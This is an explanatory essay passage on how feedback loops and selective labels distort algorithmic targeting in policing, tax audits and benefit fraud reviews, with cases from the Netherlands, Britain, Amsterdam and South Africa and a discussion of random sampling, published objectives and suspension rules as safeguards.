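After ten weeks the count is 160 errors in North and 40 in South, so North looks four times as bad. The agency can't see the problem in its results, because 100 reviews find about 10 errors wherever staff do them. The burden falls on claimants in North. Over the ten weeks, 900 people there with correct claims went through a review, and nobody in South did.

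Dividing errors by reviews exposes the mistake, since 160/1,600 and 40/400 are both 10%. But this works only if staff chose claims the same way in both districts. If South's 40 errors had come from 200 reviews prompted by tip-offs, its recorded rate would be 20%, and software that compared rates would send every review there. As ordinary reviews came in, the recorded rate would fall towards 10% without reaching it, so North would get no reviews. Rates also go out of date. If errors doubled in a district that nobody was reviewing, its recorded rate would stay the same.

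To avoid both problems, the agency can reserve 10 of its 100 weekly reviews for claims drawn at random from the two districts together. After ten weeks, it will have made about 50 random reviews in each district and found about 5 errors in each, a rate of 10%, regardless of how staff chose the other 90 reviews each week. It has to analyse the random reviews separately. If it adds them to the old counts and keeps sending the other 90 reviews to the district with more recorded errors, the totals after ten weeks are 155 and 45 errors, which is hardly better.

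Fifty reviews are also too few for a precise estimate. Five errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate between about 3% and 22%. After a year, with 260 random reviews in each district, the range narrows to about 7–14%.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

The best-known research on this loop is about police patrols. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a published version of the PredPol crime-prediction algorithm to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas, and Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate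 of white residents.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted places by 20%. The algorithm's estimate of risk in those places rose further above its estimate for the rest of the city, although drug use had not changed.

The records were a poor measure of crime to begin with. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about models that predict re-arrest when courts want to know about reoffending. Even if such a model predicts arrests accurately, it can be quite inaccurate about crime.

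*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the feedback mathematically as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. The colour of a ball drawn each day determines which neighbourhood is patrolled. The ball then goes back into the urn, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. Patrols are therefore sent to neighbourhoods in proportion to their recorded crime, whereas in the two-district example they all go to the district with the most recorded crime.

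Under this milder rule, if the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates and start with 60 balls and 40, the first neighbourhood's share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. The initial imbalance tends to persist, but on average it does not grow. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share eventually approaches 100%.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose two neighbourhoods start with equal records, and patrols find crime on 20% of visits to one and 10% of visits to the other. The split reaches nine to one when the smaller record has grown about ninefold. If the rates are 11% and 10%, the smaller record has to grow more than three-billionfold to reach the same split. The end state that the theorem establishes is therefore of little practical interest when the difference in rates is small.

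The paper's correction is to record only some of the findings. A finding in one neighbourhood adds a ball with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's current share of the urn. In the two districts, 100 reviews split 60 to 40 would find 6 errors in North and 4 in South. The agency would record 40% of North's errors and 60% of South's, or 2.4 from each, so the records would move towards equality. In general, they move towards the ratio of the true rates. The correction works only if every neighbourhood has some chance of a visit, and it can't help if officers look harder or arrest more readily in one place than in another.

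### Do deployed systems behave this way?

PredPol's developers objected that police forces did not use the product as the simulation had. The company said its software used crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, not drug arrests. A burglary report doesn't depend on a patrol being nearby, but Ensign and colleagues found that reports from residents weaken the runaway effect without removing it.

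*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field trial in Los Angeles in which police followed the algorithm's predictions on some randomly chosen days and human analysts' predictions on others. The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the randomised design is strong, and a field trial is better evidence about a working system than a simulation. However, the trial compared the algorithm only with analysts, who also worked from police records and could have shared its blind spots.

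Victims' reports have gaps as well. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often victims in each district went to the police. Prediction models trained on the reports missed some high-crime areas where victims reported less often. An agency that relies on tip-offs may also miss problems in places where people seldom report them.

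The feedback loop is a real mechanism, and its strength depends on the share of the data that comes from the system's own choices. In a benefits agency that share is often close to 100%, because overpayments have no victim who would notice and report them.

### A bandit with two jobs

In the two-district example, random reviews find as many errors as any others. When targeting works, they find fewer errors than targeted reviews, which matters to tax authorities. The IRS wants audits that bring in unpaid tax, but it also uses random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what everybody owes and what they pay.

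Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to combine the two. In their bandit, each tax return is a lever with its own description, and the system picks a batch every year. The batch has to raise revenue and support an unbiased estimate for the whole population. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, works as follows:

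1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much unpaid tax each return would yield.
2. The system groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It gives bins with higher predictions more audits, but leaves every return some chance.
4. It chooses at random within each bin, so it knows each return's probability of selection.
5. It estimates the population total by dividing each finding by that probability.

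An invented example shows why the last step works. A model scores 1,000 of 10,000 returns as high risk and the other 9,000 as low risk. Errors occur in 40% of the high-risk returns and 5% of the low-risk ones, so 400 + 450 = 850 returns contain errors, a true rate of 8.5%. The authority audits 900 of the high-risk returns and 180 of the low-risk ones.

| Bin | Chance of audit | Errors found | Errors found ÷ chance |
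|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.9 | 360 | 400 |
| Low risk | 0.02 | 9 | 450 |
| Total | | 369 | 850 |

The raw hit rate is 369 out of 1,080, or 34%, which is four times the true rate. Weighting the findings gives the correct rate of 8.5%. If the authority had used all 1,080 audits on the highest scores, it would have found about 404 errors instead of 369 but learned almost nothing about the 9,000 low-risk cases. The weighted estimate is fragile, however, because each low-risk finding stands for 50 errors. Finding 6 instead of 9, which could easily happen by chance, would lower the estimated rate from 8.5% to 7%.

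Henderson and colleagues tested the method by replaying past random audits. It raised about as much revenue as a greedy system that always chose the cases with the highest predictions and, unlike the greedy system, produced unbiased population estimates. The loss from exploration was therefore much smaller than in the invented example.

The greedy system still raised good revenue, so selective labels do not always ruin a system's ability to find errors, especially if it starts with data from random audits. But they do make its estimates for the people it doesn't audit unreliable. The test replayed fixed returns, so it could not measure how taxpayers would react. A sampling method also cannot settle whether audits should aim for revenue or another objective, and that choice can change who gets audited.

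### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch tax authority began using a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it kept learning while in use. Officials examined the applications with the highest risk scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of this input unlawful and discriminatory.

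These labels were faulty as well as selective. As officials then applied the law, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit, so "incorrect" covered minor slips as well as deliberate fraud. If officials had been more suspicious of families without Dutch citizenship, they would have recorded more faults among them, and the model would have learned to send more of these families for examination. The system also didn't explain high scores to officials, which made it hard for them to notice when a score had no good basis.

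The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. It shows how a wrong label could harm a family, but not how much harm the learning loop added, because many of the families came under suspicion in other ways, including group investigations of childcare agencies and their customers.

### Choosing Universal Credit reviews in Britain

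Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Targeted Case Reviews to check whether people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, are getting the right amount. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) says DWP used simple rules to select most of the claims and chose some at random. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims.

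A few weeks earlier, an MP had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation since 2023, what share of referrals had been upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use them to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. This is consistent with the test, since a case review is not a fraud investigation. But an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, so a model that selects claims for review can still affect who is investigated.

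DWP estimates that the reviews have saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. It adds the overpayments it detects to those it assumes would have followed if nobody had intervened, and much of the total is money it expects not to pay out in future. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives two totals for the period to March 2025: £1,168 million if prevented payments are counted when staff find the error, and £581 million if they are counted when they would have gone out.

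The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School has spent two years studying the reviews with the Welfare Benefits Unit, the charity that published *Targeted Case Review*. The Lab also points out that only 21% of reviews find an error, so about four in five people reviewed had a correct claim. DWP's own figures, which count underpayments as errors too, match this.

| Year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect | Share |
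|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |

The fall from 32% to 20% has several possible causes. The programme grew 38-fold, so it probably ran out of the most suspicious claims. Universal Credit overpayments were also falling, from 12.4% of spending to 9.7% in the last year of the table. The mix of claims changed too. *DWP's targeted case review* (CPAG) notes that the programme started with lower-risk claims from the pandemic, which makes the high first-year rate harder to explain.

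A random sample ought to settle whether targeting works, and DWP has one. Its *Background information and methodology note* describes a yearly exercise in which specially trained, independent staff review randomly selected cases. For 2024–25 that exercise found errors in 24% of Universal Credit claims, while targeted reviews found them in 20%, so at face value the targeting did worse than random selection.

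DWP replies that the two figures are not comparable, because the random exercise counts any error of 10p or more while targeted reviews are meant to find larger ones. It says targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. If that advantage held in 2024–25, random reviews under the programme's own standard would have found errors in about 8% of claims. This is possible if most errors in the yearly sample are small or hard for the programme's agents to spot. The programme's own random cases would give a fairer comparison, because the same agents review them to the same standard, but the published totals combine random and targeted cases.

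The programme did begin with such a comparison. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), a paper for the programme's board, explains that agents first tested randomly selected cases. They would then compare the error rate and savings of these cases with those of claims flagged by risk rules, "to find the most lucrative". The method avoids selective labels, but its goal is close to that of the invented agency, which was money recovered per review.

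The new model's training data matter for the same reason. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that DWP told MPs at an earlier stage that its AI would use details from historical cases, and admitted that it was biased. A model trained mostly on claims that the old rules selected would learn little about the kinds of claim those rules passed over.

### The earlier model for advances

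Since May 2022, DWP has used another model to score each request for an advance, which is an early payment to someone waiting for their first Universal Credit money. A caseworker reviews the high-scoring requests before DWP pays, and DWP feeds the outcomes back into the model. As safeguards, DWP mixes in requests from a randomly chosen control group and hides the scores, so caseworkers don't know which requests the model picked.

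The control group shows that the model detects fraud at about three times the rate of random selection, but it can still raise many false alarms. For instance, if 5% of randomly selected requests were fraudulent, 15% of the model's referrals would be fraudulent and 85% would be legitimate. Referral typically delayed a request by one day, and claimants also had to find extra evidence.

In its assessment for 2024–25, DWP found that the model referred people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals more often than the confirmed fraud among them justified. A Guardian investigation cited by Big Issue had also found that DWP's fraud model wrongly selected people from some groups more than others. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that DWP's earlier tools also flagged disabled claimants disproportionately. Of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, DWP could check only age, because too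 few claimants had answered its optional questions about the others.

DWP concluded that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, and said it would try to improve it. In its reply about the new test, DWP said that staff would always make the decisions on selected cases and that some criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

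The promise that staff will decide doesn't answer the main objection, because being selected is itself a burden. Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence, and their payments can be suspended if they miss the deadline. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that their accounts raise significant questions about fair process. The sample is too small to establish how common bad experiences are.

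The control group also has limits. In a letter to MPs summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), DWP put fraud in advances for 2024–25 at anywhere between zero and £60 million because it had no formal programme of random checks to measure that fraud.

### When people respond to the score

Everything so far assumes that the claims stay the same whichever ones the agency chooses to examine. In practice, people react to the agency's choices, and their reactions enter the records.

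Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reviewed claims are wrong, and that another 100 are correct but the claimants withdraw because they can't find the documents in time. If the agency counts every closed claim as an error it has stopped, its hit rate rises from 20% to 30%. People who struggle with paperwork now look like a high-risk group, and the next model selects them for review more often. DWP's savings estimates include an allowance for people it suspects of closing their claims because of counter-fraud activity. Its annual statistics, *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, use a stricter test, counting a claim as fraud or claimant error only if the payment stopped or fell as a result of the review and the claimant did not meet the conditions for it. To learn how many people with valid claims withdrew, an agency would have to trace a random sample of those who left and check their entitlement.

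Applicants also adapt, which Coston and colleagues list among the threats to a model's reliability. If applicants learn that reporting a change of address triggers a review, honest people may delay reporting one and dishonest people may stop. DWP keeps its criteria secret for this reason. A falling hit rate among flagged claims could mean that people are reporting their circumstances more accurately or that they have learned to avoid the flags. An agency can use random reviews to distinguish the two, because the error rate across all claims falls in the first case but not in the second.

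Reviewers may defer to the score. If 10% of both high-scoring and low-scoring claims are wrong, but reviewers who expect to find errors catch 90% of them in high-scoring claims and only 60% in low-scoring ones, the recorded error rates would be 9% and 6%, so the score would appear to work. Random selection doesn't fix this if reviewers can see the score, so hiding it, as DWP does for advances, is as important as the random draw. Hiding the score does not remove a caseworker's own prejudice about, say, foreign names. Addressing that prejudice would require a second reviewer to judge some of the same files with those details removed.

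A difference between two groups is probably real if it persists when the agency picks claims at random, hides the scores, follows up withdrawals and applies the same standard of evidence to everybody. Some decisions can't be made at random. A court, for example, can't release defendants by lottery to see who reoffends. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If cases are assigned to judges at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' releases show what happens to people whom the strict judges would have detained. An agency could likewise compare caseworkers who review many claims with those who review few, but it would still learn nothing about claims that nobody reviews.

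Random reviews are easier to arrange for benefits, and they don't have to cost much. An agency needs about 350 random reviews in each of two groups to distinguish error rates of 10% and 15% by two standard errors. DWP spent about £358 million on 1.15 million reviews up to March 2025, or roughly £310 each, so 700 reviews would cost about £220,000. Missing data may be a bigger obstacle, since DWP can't compare error rates by disability or ethnicity without knowing which claimants belong to each group.

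## Legal limits, independent checks and published objectives in public systems

An agency may learn from random reviews that its model makes too many mistakes and still keep using it, because the model saves money or nobody is responsible for stopping it. Six safeguards can help keep such a system within bounds. Each needs information, somebody with the power to act on it, and protection against a typical failure.

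| Safeguard | Information that goes in | Who acts on it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published objective | The score, how far ahead it looks and what it leaves out | Legislators, courts and claimants' groups | The text is vague, or the system changes and the text doesn't |
| Rights as limits | The facts that the law makes decisive in each case | The official who decides, then a court | The agency checks an easier fact instead |
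| Independent measure of outcomes | Whether people were correctly paid and able to cope a year later | An auditor with no stake in the savings | Results come too late or rely on the agency's own records |
| Random sample | Decisions drawn by lot, including refusals | Reviewers who can't see the score | The sample is too small, or reviewers trust the same faulty records |
| Appeals | Overturned decisions and the reasons for them | An appeal body, then the team that runs the system | Most people with a wrong decision never appeal |
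| Suspension rule | An error rate and a threshold set in advance | A named official who can stop the system | There is no other process to fall back on |

The second safeguard treats the right as a limit, so the agency has to correct every wrongful refusal it finds, whatever the correction costs. Charging the agency for its mistakes may not stop them. If a wrongful refusal saves the agency 1,000 and it pays 200 in compensation whenever one comes to light, it gains at least 800 each time, so the compensation gives it no reason to stop.

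### Writing down what the system is for

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document, the *Reward Report*, for the first safeguard. The report records which feedback a system receives, which measures its designers considered, and why they thought the chosen situations, actions and rewards were appropriate. It also states when the report must be revised. The paper sorts risky design choices into four kinds: how far ahead the system optimises (its horizon), what it is rewarded for, what information it ignores, and how several learning systems affect one another.

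A report for the invented benefits agency might contain these entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Money recovered per review |
| Reason for choosing it | Staff already record it, and the figure is ready within weeks |
| Horizon | One review; later rent arrears or abandoned claims don't count |
| Feedback | Repayments on reviewed claims, and nothing about the others |
| Main assumption | People who repay owed the money |
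| Limit | At most 2% of reviews go to claimants whom the records list as vulnerable |
| Reasons to revise | Recoveries rise suddenly, random checks find unrecorded vulnerable claimants, or the law changes |

A reader who knows nothing about algorithms could object to the horizon or the assumption.

Gilbert and colleagues call the reports "living documents" because a system that learns by acting can change its surroundings, so some effects of its reward appear only after deployment. They extend the idea to organisations that repeatedly retrain and redeploy ordinary models, a practice they call "human-driven RL". An agency that retrains its model each year on the previous year's reviews fits that description.

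They also warn that choosing a reward is often a public policy decision. Designers need policymakers' help in setting goals and constraints, and regulators, courts and civil-society groups need to be able to examine and contest the result. The warning also applies to the invented report, where "Staff already record it" is a convenient reason for choosing recoveries but obscures a political choice about how much hardship to accept. Publishing the entry doesn't make that choice legitimate, but it gives legislators something definite to accept or reject.

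### Measures that are harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) recommends that designers imagine how people would game a measure before adopting it, and review it at set intervals afterwards. Designers can also combine several measures, since improving one often requires different behaviour from improving another. Even a crude extra measure may help. If a school's score depends only on reading and arithmetic, recording the hours spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop it.

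Two other suggestions are to keep a measure secret and to choose it only after the work is done. Suppose a ministry could judge an office on any of four measures, and the managers have a month of effort to spare. They can game one measure, which raises it by 12 points and leaves the rest unchanged, or improve the work, which raises all four by 5. If they know which measure counts, gaming it gains 12 points and better work gains 5. If the ministry picks the measure at random at the end of the year, gaming gains 3 points on average and better work still gains 5. Random selection fails to discourage gaming if one trick improves all four measures, as turning away difficult claimants might.

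Each method has drawbacks. Manheim notes that delayed feedback motivates people less, that secrecy damages trust, and that choosing measures afterwards can look like unfair discretion or lead to actual corruption. He thinks public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private firms do, and that the law may require them to be transparent. No measure can capture an incoherent goal, such as that of a committee whose members want incompatible things, and sometimes it is best not to measure at all.

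Secrecy conflicts most sharply with the duty to give reasons, since somebody who loses a benefit can't contest the decision without knowing the rule and the evidence behind it. The conflict is milder when an agency uses a secret measure to judge an office or a contractor, because no citizen's entitlement depends on it. Criteria for selecting claims to check fall in between. An agency can plausibly keep the exact cut-offs confidential, publish the objective and the kinds of data used, and let an independent auditor see everything. But a confidential criterion can be unlawful, as the use of citizenship was in the Dutch childcare-benefit model, so the auditor needs the power to have any unlawful criterion removed. Random selection avoids much of the problem, because an agency can announce it without helping anyone to cheat.

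### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had many of these safeguards when it tested Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the model calculated a risk score from municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims. A story published by the Pulitzer Center reports that the city consulted experts, ran bias tests, added technical safeguards and sought feedback from people the programme would affect. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot phase, believed that Smart Check could make the benefits system more efficient and less biased, and that early results had vindicated the approach.

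The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, and the team corrected this bias by changing how much weight different past cases had in training. The city then piloted the revised model on real applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that this led the city to scrap the system. The model had also been no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny, so it offered little benefit to outweigh the bias.

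Correcting a model's bias on one characteristic can easily leave bias on another. If half the applicants in each nationality group are women, and the model wrongly flags 30% of women's correct applications and 10% of men's, both nationality groups have a wrongful-flag rate of 20%. A test by nationality would therefore miss the gap between women and men. A pilot can also mislead if it is too small. With 100 correct applications from women and 100 from men, a difference between wrongful-flag rates of 30% and 20% could still be due to chance.

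Critics can fairly take the case as evidence that good intentions and careful design don't guarantee a fair model. The case is weaker evidence that Amsterdam's applicants are better off without a model, since caseworkers have biases too. The bias in Amsterdam's model became public partly because the city looked for it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*) that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

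### South Africa's test of need

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 who have little or no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who qualifies, using what the regulations call a "proxy means test". It checks applicants against government databases and asks banks how much money entered the applicants' accounts that month. Anyone with deposits above R624 is ineligible. If the two checks disagree, the bank's figure prevails.

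The system used a month's deposits as its proxy for need. Somebody with no earnings who borrows R200 and receives R500 from a sister for their mother's medicine has deposits of R700 and gets no grant. The two organisations that challenged the system in court, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, also complained that the check counts money twice when it moves within a household. If one partner earns R700 and passes R650 to the other, both fail the test, although they have only R350 each to live on.

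The government defended the system on grounds of cost, fraud and speed. The National Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs strong safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments. It considered bank records the most reliable proof of income, and said that without them the state would in effect be paying everybody. The government also argued that online applications were quicker and reduced fraud. Its spending already exceeded revenue by R321.6 billion in 2024/25, and excluding loans and gifts from "income" could raise the grant's annual cost to as much as R60 billion. People wrongly excluded by the checks could appeal.

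In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria accepted that such a large programme needs safeguards. But he ruled that the state may not use them to save money by shutting out people who qualify. His main findings were:

- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. A single deposit may be neither.
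- Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the state could not expect applicants to keep its records up to date.
- Online-only applications excluded people without smartphones, internet access or computer skills.
- The agency could not refuse to pay successful applicants because the year's budget had run out.

He declared the database and bank checks invalid, together with the rule that barred new evidence on appeal. He allowed the application form's questions about gifts and other help, because officials may ask about money that doesn't count as income. Each month, between 10% and 15% of approved applicants did not receive the grant, so an agency that measured its success by approvals would have missed them.

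The Treasury's reliance on appeals was the weakest part of its case, because an appeal body that sees only the original record tends to repeat the original mistake. Government lawyers conceded that the process needed to be wider. In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Roberts (2026) reports the challengers' claims that the databases have a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals fail, which they called a "massive red flag".

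A failed appeal may reveal little about whether the original refusal was correct. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and that 30 wrongly refused applicants and 35 correctly refused applicants appeal. If new evidence is allowed, 25 appeals might succeed (38%). Without new evidence, perhaps only one would succeed and 98% would fail. An agency that counted only overturned refusals as errors would report an error rate of 2.5% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, although the true rate is 30% in both. Appeals can help an agency find out what kinds of mistake occur, but it needs a random sample to estimate how common they are. Appeals may also do little to increase trust. In research described by the Max Planck Society, a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

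### When refusals shape the budget

The South African checks follow fixed rules, but the Treasury can adjust the grant's budget in response to their results. After fewer people than expected received the grant, the Treasury cut its budget from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold, and Twala concluded that the agency had underspent because of the barriers in the regulations, not because too few people were eligible. The same thing may be happening again. allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that in October 2026 the Treasury reduced the year's allocation from R36.9 billion to R35.6 billion because there were fewer beneficiaries than expected. If wrongful refusals account for part of that shortfall, the Treasury is in effect treating them as evidence that less money is needed. Basing the budget on a household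 survey's estimate of need would prevent this, because the estimate doesn't depend on who passed the checks.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal over the SRD grant on 25 August 2026. In *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, Damons (2026) reports that judgment was still pending on 25 November. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The Treasury has insisted that a policy to replace it wait for the court's ruling.

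The Treasury now estimates that, if the ruling stands, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify and the annual cost of the grant could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. At R370 a month, the extra R38 billion would pay for about 8.6 million people. Officials can point to the constitution, which requires the state to realise the right to social assistance progressively and "within its available resources", so the limit this right places on the state takes cost into account. Twala replied that calling the grant unaffordable was not enough, and described the government's cost calculations as highly speculative. Even if the state can't afford to pay everyone who qualifies, a faulty test is a poor way to ration the money, because it excludes people according to what passed through their bank accounts instead of how much they need help.

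### A rule for stopping

The challengers had also proposed a narrower remedy, requiring SASSA to disregard the bank results until the court was satisfied that it had fixed the faults. This would have worked as a suspension rule, but Twala struck the check down instead. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends an order like his. In SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, the Institute for Economic Justice complained that the government had chosen to appeal the ruling "rather than implement it". Courts are essential for deciding what the law requires, but they are slow to stop a system. Twenty-two months after the judgment, the parties still had no final answer.

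An agency can act faster if it sets the rule for suspending a system before launch. Suppose reviewers check 100 random decisions a month, and a named official must suspend the system if they find more than 10 wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the rule would trigger by chance in about 1% of months. At 15%, it would trigger in about 90%. A lower threshold would catch more bad systems but also interrupt more good ones. To stop the agency from redefining its errors, the reviewers should apply the legal test and be able to ask claimants for new evidence.

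Officials are right that suspending software can also cause harm. If an agency suspends software that approves claims, people may wait weeks for money, and if it pays everyone provisionally in the meantime, it will pay some who don't qualify. Fraud-detection software is easier to suspend, because staff can return to random reviews. Amsterdam could stop Smart Check fairly easily, since it was still a pilot and caseworkers could take over. The decision is much harder for a ministry that has already dismissed its caseworkers.

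### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Certain uses in policing, migration, education and the courts are also high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. If they have reason to believe that it puts those rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

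These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list. Until then, an agency may adopt the safeguards voluntarily, and other laws still apply. For example, EU data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects.

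The AI Act also has a gap that matters for benefits. It is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a formula like Robodebt's or a simple cut-off for bank deposits. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley takes a broader view of the South African case, arguing that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but that governments should monitor them against constitutional requirements. This approach suits public agencies better, because a wrongful refusal does the same harm whether a learned model or a fixed rule produced it.

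UK government policy requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. The records cover what a tool does, why the department uses it, what data it relies on and how staff oversee it. Departments can leave out details that would help people evade fraud checks. Unlike in a Reward Report, they do not have to explain why they chose one objective over another.

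A published record shows that a department described its tool, and a completed impact assessment shows that somebody considered the risks, but neither shows that fewer people lost money they were owed. The EU's high-risk duties can't have produced evidence of that effect before they apply. A government could test a safeguard's effect by introducing it in some offices earlier than in others and comparing wrongful decisions in random samples from both. The comparison of English and Scottish hospitals did something similar for waiting-time targets.
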